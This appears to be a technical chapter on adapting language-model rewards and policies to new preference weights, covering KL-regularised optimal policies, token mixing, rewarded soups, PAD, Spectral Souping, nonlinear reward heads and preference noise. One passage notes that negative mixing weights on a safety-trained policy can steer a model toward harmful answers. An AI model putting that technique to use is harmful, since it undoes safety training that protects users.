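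The version trained only on changes in dynamics had the largest value errors but ranked second for the quality of its actions. An agent only has to rank its actions correctly, so large value errors don't change its choice if they are the same for every action in a state. Developers therefore have to test the actions as well as the predicted values to judge whether successor features work under new weights.

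## Can a language model follow new weights without another training run?

A language model has no dynamics to learn within a single response, because each new state is just the old text with one token added. The training objective for language models also includes a KL penalty, which the navigation tasks lacked. This penalty yields an exact formula for the best policy under any preference weights, but it is difficult to generate text from that formula one token at a time.

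### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write β for the size of the KL penalty, which earlier sections called λ. For a prompt x and a linear head, the optimiser looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y|x) [w·φ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum is over all possible responses y and π_ref is the reference policy. The solution is

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w·φ(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

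where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives w·φ = β log(π_w/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that into the first expression cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_w).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π_w and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

In the wasps' nest example, the reference policy writes the careful response B 1% of the time, and under weights of (0.4, 0.6) B leads A by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies B's odds by e², or about 7.4, so B's probability rises to about 7%. With β = 0.02, it rises above 99%. Multiplying all the weights by five has the same effect as dividing β by five, so the size of w matters here as well as its proportions.

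### Building it from policies trained for single objectives

Suppose a developer has already trained one policy for each feature, with the same β and the same reference policy. The formula for the policy πᵢ that is best for φᵢ alone shows that exp(φᵢ/β) is proportional to πᵢ/π_ref. Substituting this for every feature gives

π_w ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σwᵢ) · π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · π_d^w_d.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the weights sum to 1, the reference policy drops out, and the best policy is the normalised product of the single-objective policies, each raised to the power of its weight. The developer needs neither a reward model nor another training run to follow new weights.

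Multiplying the policies' probabilities gives a very different result from averaging them. In the wasps' nest example with β = 0.1, the policy trained only for helpfulness writes B about 0.02% of the time, and the one trained only for harmlessness writes it 80% of the time. At weights of (0.4, 0.6), averaging these probabilities would give B a 48% chance, while the normalised product gives 7%, which matches the direct calculation.

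### Why mixing next-token predictions is only approximate

Normalising the product over whole responses would require summing over every possible response, and there are far too many. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Practical methods therefore form the product one token at a time. At each step they raise each policy's next-token probabilities to that policy's weight, multiply the results and normalise. This is the same as taking a weighted sum of the policies' logits, the scores that a language model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities.

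A small example shows what goes wrong. A response begins with token a or token b, and the reference policy picks them with equal probability. After b, the response has features (1, 1). After a, the next token leads to features (2, 0) or (0, 2), again with equal probability under the reference policy. The table shows how often each policy produces each response when β is 1.

| Policy | (2, 0), after a | (0, 2), after a | (1, 1), after b |
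|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Best for the first feature | 53.4% | 7.2% | 39.3% |
| Best for the second feature | 7.2% | 53.4% | 39.3% |
| Product of whole responses, equal weights | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Product token by token, equal weights | 30.3% | 30.3% | 39.3% |

At weights of (0.5, 0.5), every response scores 1, so the best policy is the reference policy, whose responses begin with "a" half the time. But responses from each single-objective policy begin with "a" about 61% of the time, and so do responses from their token-by-token mixture.

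The values behind these choices explain the error. With a KL penalty, the value of writing a token is a "soft" value,

Q_w = β log E[exp(w·φ/β)],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy would finish the response. For token a and the first feature alone, this is log((e² + e⁰)/2) = 1.43. The second feature gives 1.43 too, so their weighted average is also 1.43. The true value at equal weights is log((e + e)/2) = 1, the same as for b.

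Each single-objective value is calculated for a policy that favours the continuations best for that objective. After a, one policy favours (2, 0) and the other favours (0, 2), but no response can be both. The weighted average counts both benefits, so it overvalues a. In general, because Q_w is convex in w, a weighted average of the single-objective values is never too low when the weights are positive and sum to 1, but it can be much too high.

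Successor features avoid this error by holding the policy fixed, which makes the value linear in w. The optimal soft value isn't linear, because the optimal policy changes with the weights. The reference policy's successor features give both tokens a value of 1 whenever the weights sum to 1, which is correct at (0.5, 0.5) but wrong at (1, 0). There, a policy based on these values would still begin with token a only half the time, while the optimal policy does so 61% of the time.

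So far the mistake does not reduce the reward, since all the responses score the same at equal weights. Now suppose that b leads to (1.2, 1.2), which makes it the better choice for a user with equal weights. The best policy then writes a 45% of the time, but the mixture writes it 56% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes a only 12% of the time, while the mixture writes it more than 99.9% of the time. The mixture can therefore miss a response that serves both objectives fairly well, because the specialised policies each give a high probability to the same other first token for different reasons. This problem can get worse as the KL penalty gets smaller.

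Liu and colleagues compared token mixing with retraining in a simpler case, with a single reward. They mixed one trained policy with its reference policy, which amounts to changing β. On a summarisation task, they found that mixtures between the two models, or close to that range, behaved much like policies retrained with the corresponding β. The mixtures differed more from the retrained policies as they extrapolated further beyond the trained policy. In a demonstration with a chat model, giving the trained policy a weight of 10 produced text that was starting to lose coherence.

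### Multi-objective decoding and rewarded soups

In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply token mixing to several objectives and call it multi-objective decoding. They train one policy per objective and, at each step, choose the token with the highest weighted sum of the policies' log-probabilities. One limitation they list is that working token by token may make the results worse.

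The main alternative is rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023. It averages the policies' parameters instead of their predictions. For preference weights of (0.4, 0.6), a developer adds 40% of each parameter in one network to 60% of the same parameter in the other. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, whereas multi-objective decoding runs every policy at every token. However, rewarded soups requires policies with the same architecture and starting point, while multi-objective decoding only requires a shared tokeniser.

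Averaging parameters has a weaker theoretical basis. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, the best policy for the new weights is not always an average of the existing policies' parameters. They also show how averaging can fail. An attention layer multiplies two matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves its output unchanged. But if one policy has the original matrices and another has the reversed ones, an equal average sets both matrices to zero. Policies fine-tuned from the same model are unlikely to differ this much, which may be why rewarded soups often works.

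In experiments, multi-objective decoding generally did better than rewarded soups. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. Retraining a policy for each set of weights gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour, but on a summarisation task, multi-objective decoding generally did better than retraining. Because retraining optimises imperfectly, its results aren't an upper limit on what a mixture can achieve.

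Shi and colleagues also mixed three existing models, one trained for coding, one for safety and one for general answer quality. Higher scores are better in every column except toxicity.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Coding | Maths | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Quality model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
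| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

All three mixtures did better at reasoning than any of the models alone, and the last one was also the best at coding. But the nearly equal mixture was worse at coding than each of its three components. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this case, since the coding model learned by imitating examples and had no KL penalty. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a mixture's abilities will fall between its parts' abilities, and has to test each set of weights.

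Token mixing works even with negative weights. Shi and colleagues mixed a policy trained on which answers were better with one trained on which were safer. As they moved the weights from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, but the responses remained readable, whereas rewarded soups produced a single repeated word. So anyone who can run a policy trained to be safer and choose the weights can also use it to steer a model towards harmful answers.

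### PAD: reward features at every token

Rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding reuse trained policies and do not use a reward model after training. *PAD* reuses reward features instead. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network, the personalised reward model, to produce features for each possible next token and weights for each preference.

The user states a preference in words, such as wanting expert and comprehensive answers. Training starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and has two stages. The first stage fixes every entry of w at 1 while the network learns its features from pairwise comparisons of responses. The second stage freezes the network and trains a small added head to turn the stated preference into w.

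The first stage resembles training on a single overall score, which can leave a network without the distinctions it needs for other weights. PAD may avoid this because its training prompts include the stated preference, so the network can respond to it directly. But then the features change with the preference, and the experiments don't show how much of the adaptation comes from w.

At each token, PAD does the following:

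1. It takes the ten most likely next tokens according to the base language model.
2. For each one, it computes a feature vector of log-ratios between the trained reward model and a frozen copy of the network that training started from.
3. It adds the weighted sum of these features, times a constant that sets the strength of the guidance, to the base model's log-probability, and writes the token with the highest total.

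The derivation of this rule does not make clear which policy its values describe. It first uses the successor features of the base language model, which describe that model's behavior rather than the best policy's. Later, *PAD* uses the same linear form for the optimal values, which in general are not linear in w. In practice, the rule multiplies the base model's token probabilities by weighted ratios, so it is another form of token mixing and has the same weakness.

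PAD also adapts the bound for generalised policy improvement, but the bound doesn't cover PAD's procedure because it uses only one set of values instead of comparing a library of policies.

The experiments used harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as objectives, and GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the base model. PAD's average win rate was 84% when it pursued one objective at a time and 78% with all three together. The 78% is comparable with results from methods that gave all three objectives equal weight. Of these, multi-objective decoding won 74% of the time and rewarded soups 59%, but personalised soups, which also averages parameters as rewarded soups does, won 81%. PAD's average reward-model score rose from 0.32 to 1.28 with one objective at a time, and about five-sixths of that rise came from humour.

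Humour also shows why guiding each token can achieve more than choosing among finished responses. The base model scored −0.92 on humour. Picking the best of ten complete responses with PAD's reward model raised this only to −0.78, probably because the base model rarely wrote anything funny. Guiding each token raised it to 0.82. Guiding each token took about twice the base model's generation time, compared with ten times for best-of-ten, and both methods needed about twice the memory. On harmlessness, where the base model presumably already wrote some good answers, best-of-ten did slightly better than guiding each token.

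PAD also transferred to new preferences. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a base Llama 3 model for combinations of qualities absent from training, such as expert, informative and creative. PAD won these comparisons more often than two alternative methods did. These preferences were explicit instructions, but *PAD* acknowledges that real users often leave theirs implicit in their questions or past conversations.

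### Spectral Souping: learning the mixture

Token mixing is wrong when it uses the user's preference weights as mixture weights, but other mixture weights might work. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, train a basis of specialised policies in advance and learn from a new user's comparisons how to mix them. (Barreto is one of the co-authors.)

Chow and colleagues assume that the reward for each token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the reference model's hidden state. This is a strong assumption, which they justify on the grounds that large models have rich representations. They also assume that the text depends only on a limited window of recent tokens. From these two assumptions, they derive that the optimal soft values for any such reward are also a weighted sum of those same numbers.

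This doesn't contradict the example with tokens a and b. The result is that, for each w, some list of coefficients on the hidden state gives the right values, but averaging the single-objective coefficients with weights w may not produce that list. If the specialised policies span enough directions, some mixture of them will give the right values, but its weights may be very different from w.

In the version of the example where b leads to (1.2, 1.2), with β = 1, the mixture that reproduces the best policy for equal preferences gives each single-objective policy a weight of about −0.43. The reference policy gets the rest, so that the weights sum to 1. The single-objective policies get negative weights, even though the user values both features, because both policies favour a while b serves this user better. The mixture therefore has to move away from what the two policies have in common.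 It would be simpler to add a policy trained for equal preferences.

To fit the mixture weights α₁ to α_K, Chow and colleagues use each specialised policy as if it were a reward feature. For a response y, let

R_k(y) = β Σ log(π_k(token) / π_ref(token)),

where the sum is over the tokens of the response. This is high when policy k is more likely than the reference policy to write that response. Given a user's comparisons, the program minimises the average of

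−log σ(Σ α_k (R_k(chosen) − R_k(rejected))).

The same logistic regression used in adaptation with frozen reward features fits the new weights, and there are only K of them. To generate text, the program mixes the policies' logits using these weights. Another version samples tokens from the reference policy and rejects some of them. It performed about as well but becomes slow when the user's best policy is far from the reference.

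However, the regression may not find the mixture that the theory requires. If policy k is exactly optimal for its own reward, R_k(y) equals that reward up to a constant. With enough comparisons, the regression will recover the user's preference weights, which are (0.5, 0.5) in the example, rather than the −0.43 that gives the right behaviour. A larger basis should reduce this problem, because some of its policies will already be compromises between objectives.

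Chow and colleagues prove two bounds for the mixture that maximises the user's reward. The first limits the mixture's KL divergence from the tailored policy, and this bound shrinks to zero as the mixture's values approach the tailored policy's values. The second limits the loss in performance and has two extra terms. One grows with the mismatch between the user's preference weights and the relative sizes of the mixture weights, and the other penalises negative mixture weights. In the example, the exact mixture has negative weights, so the second bound is above zero even though no performance is lost. Chow and colleagues say that the bound is not tight.

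### How close did the mixtures come to tailored policies?

The researchers tested the method in three domains. A Gemma 3 model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, expanded a user's prompts for an image generator over five turns, and coached people on their sleep. For comparison, the researchers trained a tailored policy on each held-out user's own feedback. Each domain had five held-out users, all simulated, though an appendix gives eight for UltraFeedback. The last column shows the basis size below which performance dropped sharply.

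| Domain | Specialised policies | How the researchers simulated held-out users | Share of tailored performance | Sharp drop below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 30 | Public reward models | 83% | 7 policies |
| Image prompts | 32 | Models of satisfaction with a whole session | 88% | 5 policies |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | Gemini 1.5 Flash with different scoring rules | 72% | 13 policies |

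Spectral Souping outperformed PAD, a variant of PAD based on successor features, and personalised soups. It also adapted faster than the alternatives in the image and coaching domains. Chow and colleagues attribute its advantage over PAD to mixing the values of optimal policies instead of using reward weights. This explanation fits the theory, although the fitted weights may not be the ones the theory requires.

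The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how the unadapted model scored. If it had already reached 70% of the tailored policy's performance, a result of 83% would mean that adaptation achieved less than half of the possible gain. The method avoids a training run for each user, but only after the developer has done between 15 and 32 runs. This makes sense for a service with many users, but not for a developer who wants to change the balance once.

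Performance dropped with a smaller basis, as the span condition would predict when applied to policies instead of reward features. As the researchers removed specialised policies, eventually no choice of mixture weights could combine the remaining ones into what the held-out users wanted. The largest model, at 4 billion parameters, lost performance more gradually than the smaller ones.

UltraFeedback needed seven policies even though its responses are rated on only four attributes. One reason could be that policies for single attributes don't mix into good compromises, as with tokens a and b. Another could be that the researchers removed policies at random. If the 30 policies were divided about evenly among the four attributes, a random four would include one for each attribute only about 11% of the time, so a carefully chosen basis might be smaller. Sleep coaching is more worrying, because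 performance fell once fewer than 13 of the 15 policies remained. The original 15 may therefore already have been too few, which could partly explain why this domain had the lowest score.

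## What goes wrong when the reward head is nonlinear?

Successor features, multi-objective decoding and Spectral Souping all assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, but many useful rewards are not. For example, a developer may want every response to be both helpful and harmless, so that a very high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. Whether such a requirement prevents reuse depends on where the nonlinearity enters.

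### Three places for the nonlinearity

Nonlinearity in the network that computes the features φ(x, y) does no harm, because new weights act only on that network's output. The small networks that adapted badly to simulated users are also examples of nonlinear reward heads.

Successor features rely on a policy's expected features determining its expected reward. This no longer holds when the reward head is nonlinear, for example when it takes the minimum or the product of two features, or when it is a small neural network.

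The third possibility is a head that applies an increasing function f to a weighted sum of the features, so that r = f(w·φ). This head is also nonlinear, but the nonlinearity is milder because f never changes which of two responses scores higher. Best-of-n selection therefore outputs the same response with or without f.

Applying a nonlinear function f to the weighted sum of features can change which policy is best. Suppose policy A always writes responses whose weighted sum is 0.5, while policy B's responses have sums of 1.2 and 0 equally often. B has the higher average sum, at 0.6. But if the reward is the square root of the sum, A's average reward is 0.71 and B's is 0.55. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also changes, because it depends on differences in reward, and f stretches some differences and shrinks others.

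### Why average features are not enough

Suppose the reward is the smaller of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares four policies.

| What the policy writes | Mean features | Minimum of the means | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0), equally often | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
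| Always (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every response from the first policy fails on one count, so its true reward is 0, but the reward computed from its mean features is 0.5. No formula that uses only mean features can fix this, because the first two policies have identical mean features but different rewards. An agent that relied on mean features would choose the first policy over the last and get a reward of 0 instead of 0.4.

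Taking the minimum of two features' means can overstate the expected minimum but never understate it, because averaging first smooths out the low values. For the maximum, the error goes the other way.

Successor features also sum features over time, which causes the same problem even without randomness. A policy that collects (1, 0) at the first step and (0, 1) at the second has successor features of (1, 0.9) when γ = 0.9. The minimum of these totals is 0.9, even though one of the two features is 0 at each step. If the developer only wants both totals to be high, 0.9 is the right answer, so they have to decide whether the requirement applies to each step or to the whole episode.

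Best-of-n selection still works with a nonlinear head because it scores finished responses, and a program can compute the minimum of a response's frozen features as easily as their weighted sum. But if the head has adjustable parameters of its own, fitting them to a new user's choices may no longer be a convex problem.

### The case for nonlinear heads

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of features. Suppose three responses have features of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). A user who wants a response that is tolerable on both features would pick the third. Scoring each response by its lower feature value would rank the third first, but no weighted sum with positive weights can do so. If the weights sum to 1, the third response always scores 0.45, while one of the others scores at least 0.5.

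Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* that when rewards are added, one dangerously low reward can be outweighed by several good ones, and training keeps improving rewards that are already high enough. Their alternative comes from economics, where utility from a good rises steeply when a person has little of it and flattens out when the person has plenty. They doubled every harmlessness reward below zero and replaced every harmlessness reward r above zero with ln(1 + r), so −3 became −6 and 3 became 1.39. They then added the result to an unchanged helpfulness reward and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the total.

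A language model then compared responses from the model trained on the transformed reward with responses from a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. If ties count as half a win, the harmlessness figure falls to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties. The plain sum weighted both rewards equally, so giving harmlessness more weight might have produced some of the same gain.

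Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from the Bradley–Terry model. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response, such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness. If r_ref is the reward of the reference response, the chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), and they train the policy on its logarithm:

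u = log σ(r − r_ref).

With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(u), the chance that the response is good. This is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy and keeping each response with probability exp(u).

The transformation preserves the ranking of responses but can change the policy a lot. Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 1.01, which seems more sensible for two responses that are both nearly always good enough.

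For several objectives, they add the transformed rewards. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum is therefore the log-probability that the response is good on both. Addition then behaves like a logical "and", as in their example of two responses:

| Response | Chance of being helpful enough | Chance of being harmless enough | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of both |
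|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Very harmless, less helpful | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw totals are equal, so training on them favours neither response. Training on the transformed rewards favours the first response by a factor of 1.8. With a small PaLM 2 model, summing the transformed rewards gave better results than summing the raw ones at every strength of KL penalty. The raw sum usually did worse than the starting model on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

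The reference response also solves a problem that any nonlinear head has. Comparisons leave the term c(x) undetermined, which doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt but can affect how a minimum ranks them. Suppose a response has raw rewards of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, so the minimum is 1. Adding 3 to the harmlessness of every response to that prompt fits the comparisons equally well, but the minimum is now 2 and comes from helpfulness. Subtracting r_ref cancels this shift, while a fixed threshold of zero, like the one Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose, leaves it in place.

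Both methods transform each reward separately and then add the results. A developer could therefore treat the transformed rewards as the features and weight them, as in w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. The nonlinearity is then part of computing the features, and the head is linear again. This works as long as the thresholds stay fixed. A user with a stricter standard of harmlessness would need a new reference response, and therefore a new feature, not just a new weight. Both experiments optimised one fixed objective, so they are evidence for nonlinear rewards but not for reusing them under new weights.

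### A diffusion head on frozen features

A more complicated head can also extract more from the same frozen network. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps ArmoRM's frozen language model but replaces its linear map to 19 attribute scores with a diffusion network of about 12 million parameters. This network starts from random numbers and removes noise in ten steps to produce a plausible set of 19 scores for the response. It does this 32 times, and the final score is the unweighted average over all samples and attributes.

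The diffusion head averaged 66.2 over six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM. More than half of the gain came from RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where the diffusion head scored 78.0 and ArmoRM 64.6. Without RMB, the lead was about 2 points, and ArmoRM scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2 (66.5 to 65.6). Random sampling doesn't explain the overall gain, since ten repetitions averaged 65.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Scoring with the diffusion head took about 1.6 times as long as with the frozen model's original head.

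The researchers describe the data and backbone as matched, but ArmoRM also uses its gate, so the two models differ in how they combine the attributes as well as in how they predict them. ArmoRM may also be a weak baseline. The frozen model's original single-score head, which its developers trained on other data, averaged 64.3.

This head computes 19 scores as a nonlinear function of the frozen hidden state. The final score is a weighted sum of their averages, so the head is linear if those averages are treated as the features. The weights are equal, but a developer could replace them. The experiments measured accuracy and the results of training a policy on one fixed score, but didn't test other weights. They also tested a score that is nonlinear in the samples, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which penalises responses whose sampled scores vary widely. It improved best-of-n selection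 by less than 0.4 points in every setting.

### What it takes to evaluate a nonlinear reward

A program has to store more than a policy's mean features to predict the expected value of a nonlinear reward. The table shows how much it would store for each state and action with 32 features.

| What the program stores | Numbers to store | Rewards it can evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each feature | 32 | Weighted sums |
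| Means of the features, their squares and their products in pairs | 560 | Quadratic functions |
| Distribution of each feature separately, in 11 bins | 352 | Sums of functions of one feature each |
| Joint distribution of all the features, in 11 bins each | about 2 × 10³³ | Any function, up to the width of a bin |

A linear reward head can represent a nonlinear term if that term is added as a feature. Barreto and colleagues, who introduced successor features, point out that the linear form excludes no reward function in principle, because one of the features could be the reward itself. Suppose we add a third feature, min(φ₁, φ₂). The policy that writes responses with features (1, 0) or (0, 1) equally often then has mean features of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and weights of (0, 0, 1) give the correct reward of 0. The reward model needs no retraining, since the new feature can be computed from the old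 ones, but every policy in the library needs a new successor feature.

The enlarged feature set is exact only for rewards within its span. A user who wants min(φ₁, 2φ₂) would need another feature. Adding every square and product covers more rewards, but adaptation then has to estimate 560 weights instead of 32 from the same few comparisons.

**Learning the distribution of future features.** Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2023), in *Successor Feature Representations*, replace the expected features with a function ξ, which gives the discounted probability of meeting each possible feature vector φ:

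ξ^π(s, a, φ) = P(φ₁ = φ) + γP(φ₂ = φ) + γ²P(φ₃ = φ) + …

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the feature vectors at successive steps. The value under any reward function R is then

Q^π(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξ^π(s, a, φ),

where the sum is over all feature vectors. For the policy that writes (1, 0) or (0, 1), ξ is 0.5 for each of these vectors. The minimum is 0 for both, so the value is correctly 0. An agent can learn ξ in much the same way as ordinary successor features and use it for generalised policy improvement. The bound on the loss still grows with the distance between the new reward and the nearest reward in the library, so this method doesn't make up for a missing policy.

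Reinke and Alameda-Pineda tested their method in four connected rooms with objects of two colours and two shapes. In the nonlinear tasks, every combination of colour and shape had its own random reward, so an orange box could be valuable even if orange objects and boxes generally weren't. Ordinary successor features used a linear approximation to each reward. The two methods performed about equally well when the rewards were nearly linear, but on the least linear rewards ordinary successor features collected less than half as much reward. Some of the new method's advantage must come from something other than handling nonlinear rewards, because it also did better when the rewards were exactly linear. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda suggest that a network can approximate ξ more easily than ordinary successor features.

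The advantage also disappeared when the agents had to learn the features, and both methods performed well below the new method with the true features. The agents learned their features from the first 20 of 300 tasks, so the features didn't represent nonlinear effects that appeared later. Updating the features during later tasks would make the successor features of older policies unusable.

Continuous features are harder to handle because the sum over feature vectors becomes an integral that is usually intractable. In a driving task with rewards based on the distances to three markers, the researchers divided each distance into bins and learned a separate distribution for each. Their method did best when given the true reward functions, while ordinary successor features did worse than Q-learning. But when their method estimated the reward with a linear model, it also did worse than Q-learning.

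Separate distributions were enough in the driving task because the reward was a sum of one function per distance, but they don't determine the expected value of a minimum. The policy that writes (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the policy that writes (1, 1) or (0, 0) both give each feature a value of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, but their expected minimums are 0 and 0.5. Telling them apart requires the joint distribution, whose size grows exponentially with the number of features.

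Even when the reward is nonlinear in the features, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the situations it leads to, so a sample of those situations can be used to estimate it. *Operator Deep Q-Learning* (2022) transfers to new rewards by evaluating them on stored examples and combining the results with learned weights. Successor features are a special case of this method. For a language model that writes a single response, a developer could sample 1,000 responses to a prompt from each policy, keep their feature vectors and average any new reward over them. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of each average is at most 0.016. But this evaluates whole policies on one prompt. Choosing each token this way would require new samples after every candidate token.

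**Approximating the head locally.** The cheapest option is to keep the mean features and replace the nonlinear head g with a linear one that matches it near a typical feature vector m:

g(φ) ≈ g(m) + ∇g(m)·(φ − m).

The weights are the gradient ∇g(m), which measures how fast the score changes with each feature. If m is the policy's own mean, the estimated expected reward is g(m), and the error is roughly half the curvature of g times the variance of the features. For the log-sigmoid transformation of a single reward, the curvature is at most 1/4, so the error is at most an eighth of that reward's variance. This limit is 0.125 for a standard deviation of 1 and 1.125 for a standard deviation of 3. The approximation therefore suits policies whose responses all have similar features. It fails for the minimum function at (0.5, 0.5), which has a kink there and therefore no gradient.

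*Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021) describes a way to learn the covariance of the future features along with their mean, so that an agent can avoid risky policies. The covariance also supplies the next term of the approximation. If the reward is the product φ₁φ₂, the local approximation gives 0.25 for the policy that writes (1, 0) or (0, 1). Adding the covariance of the two features, −0.25, gives the correct answer of 0. Over several steps, the covariance describes the discounted totals, so it can correct for a nonlinear function of the total but not for a product or minimum at each step.

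### Refitting the head after learning one nonlinear reward

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when a network learns features from a nonlinear reward and researchers then freeze them. The paper represents a prompt and response as a list x of d normally distributed numbers. The true reward is f(θ·x), where θ is a hidden direction, θ·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and f is a polynomial with an upper limit. This is called a single-index model because the reward depends on a single direction.

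A network with one hidden layer learns the reward in two stages. The first stage trains the network on examples weighted towards high rewards, and a constant fraction of its neurons turn towards θ. The second stage freezes the neurons and refits only the last layer by regression. The refitted head is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so it is linear, and the nonlinearity is in the hidden layer below it.

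The refitted head is judged by the policy that maximizes its expected score minus a KL penalty, whose weight, β, is called the deployment temperature. At a lower temperature, the policy favors high-scoring responses more strongly, but this also magnifies the head's mistakes. Overrating a response by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05.

The paper proves an upper bound on the reward lost compared with an ideal policy at some target temperature. One part of the bound grows with the gap between the deployment temperature and the target. Another comes from errors in the refitted head and grows as the temperature falls. If f has an ordinary rounded peak and n is the number of examples used for refitting, the sampling error contributes a term proportional to

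β^(−1.375) · n^(−1/4).

Keeping this term the same at half the temperature therefore takes about 45 times as many examples. The term is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the examples cover the responses the new policy favours, and this coverage can get worse at low temperatures. Because this is an upper bound, fewer examples may be enough. Still, a head that is accurate enough at one temperature may not be accurate enough at a lower one.

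For a given tolerance, the bound determines which temperatures are admissible, and a developer would choose the one that brings the policy closest to the target. Fewer temperatures are admissible when examples are weighted during refitting by an imperfect earlier reward model instead of the observed rewards. Learning the features has its own minimum temperature, which doesn't grow with d. Below that minimum, training may concentrate on a few misleading high-reward examples before the neurons have learned θ. A developer can therefore learn the features at a higher temperature and deploy the refitted head at a lower one.

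The analysis doesn't cover multiple objectives or new preference weights. The last layer learns the same reward that trained the neurons. A user with different weights would have a different θ, but the frozen neurons have specialised in the original one. Refitting the last layer can replace f with another function of the original θ·x, but the proofs don't show that the neurons retain any other direction. Higuchi and colleagues leave rewards with several hidden directions to future work.

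## How much does preference noise limit the reuse?

A reward head of any form usually gets its weights from people's choices, which vary for reasons unrelated to stable preferences. An ordinary reward model can average this noise over hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but a new user may supply only 30.

### What counts as noise?

Suppose a user picks response B even though the reward model scores A higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens often when the scores are close. The user may also have misread a response or clicked the wrong button, which flips the label. Or the weights may be wrong for this user because they were learned from people with different preferences.

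When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, their randomness doesn't prevent maximum likelihood from recovering the true parameters with enough data, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes. Randomly flipped labels, however, make the fitted weights too small. Disagreement between people isn't noise, and averaging it away removes the differences that adaptation is supposed to learn.

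A person who consistently disagrees with others about a pair will make the same choice when judging it again, while choices caused by randomness or slips often change. Pairs with a wide gap in reward help separate randomness from slips. When one response's reward is 5 higher than the other's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater will choose the lower-scoring response less than 1% of the time, but a careless rater can click the wrong button at any gap.

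Most published measurements don't separate the causes of preference noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The two highest figures are probably not flip rates, because Pan and colleagues treat each response separately. A good response can lose a comparison to a better one, so Cleanlab may have flagged many correct labels. Bradley–Terry randomness can also produce figures of this size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), this randomness alone made 33.6% of the labels differ from the noiseless ones in a simulation of 300,000 comparisons.

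*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices in two tasks with a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's reward 55% and 60% of the time. The paper treats this as label noise, but random flips alone would exceed 50% only by chance. The raters may have been judging something other than the reward.

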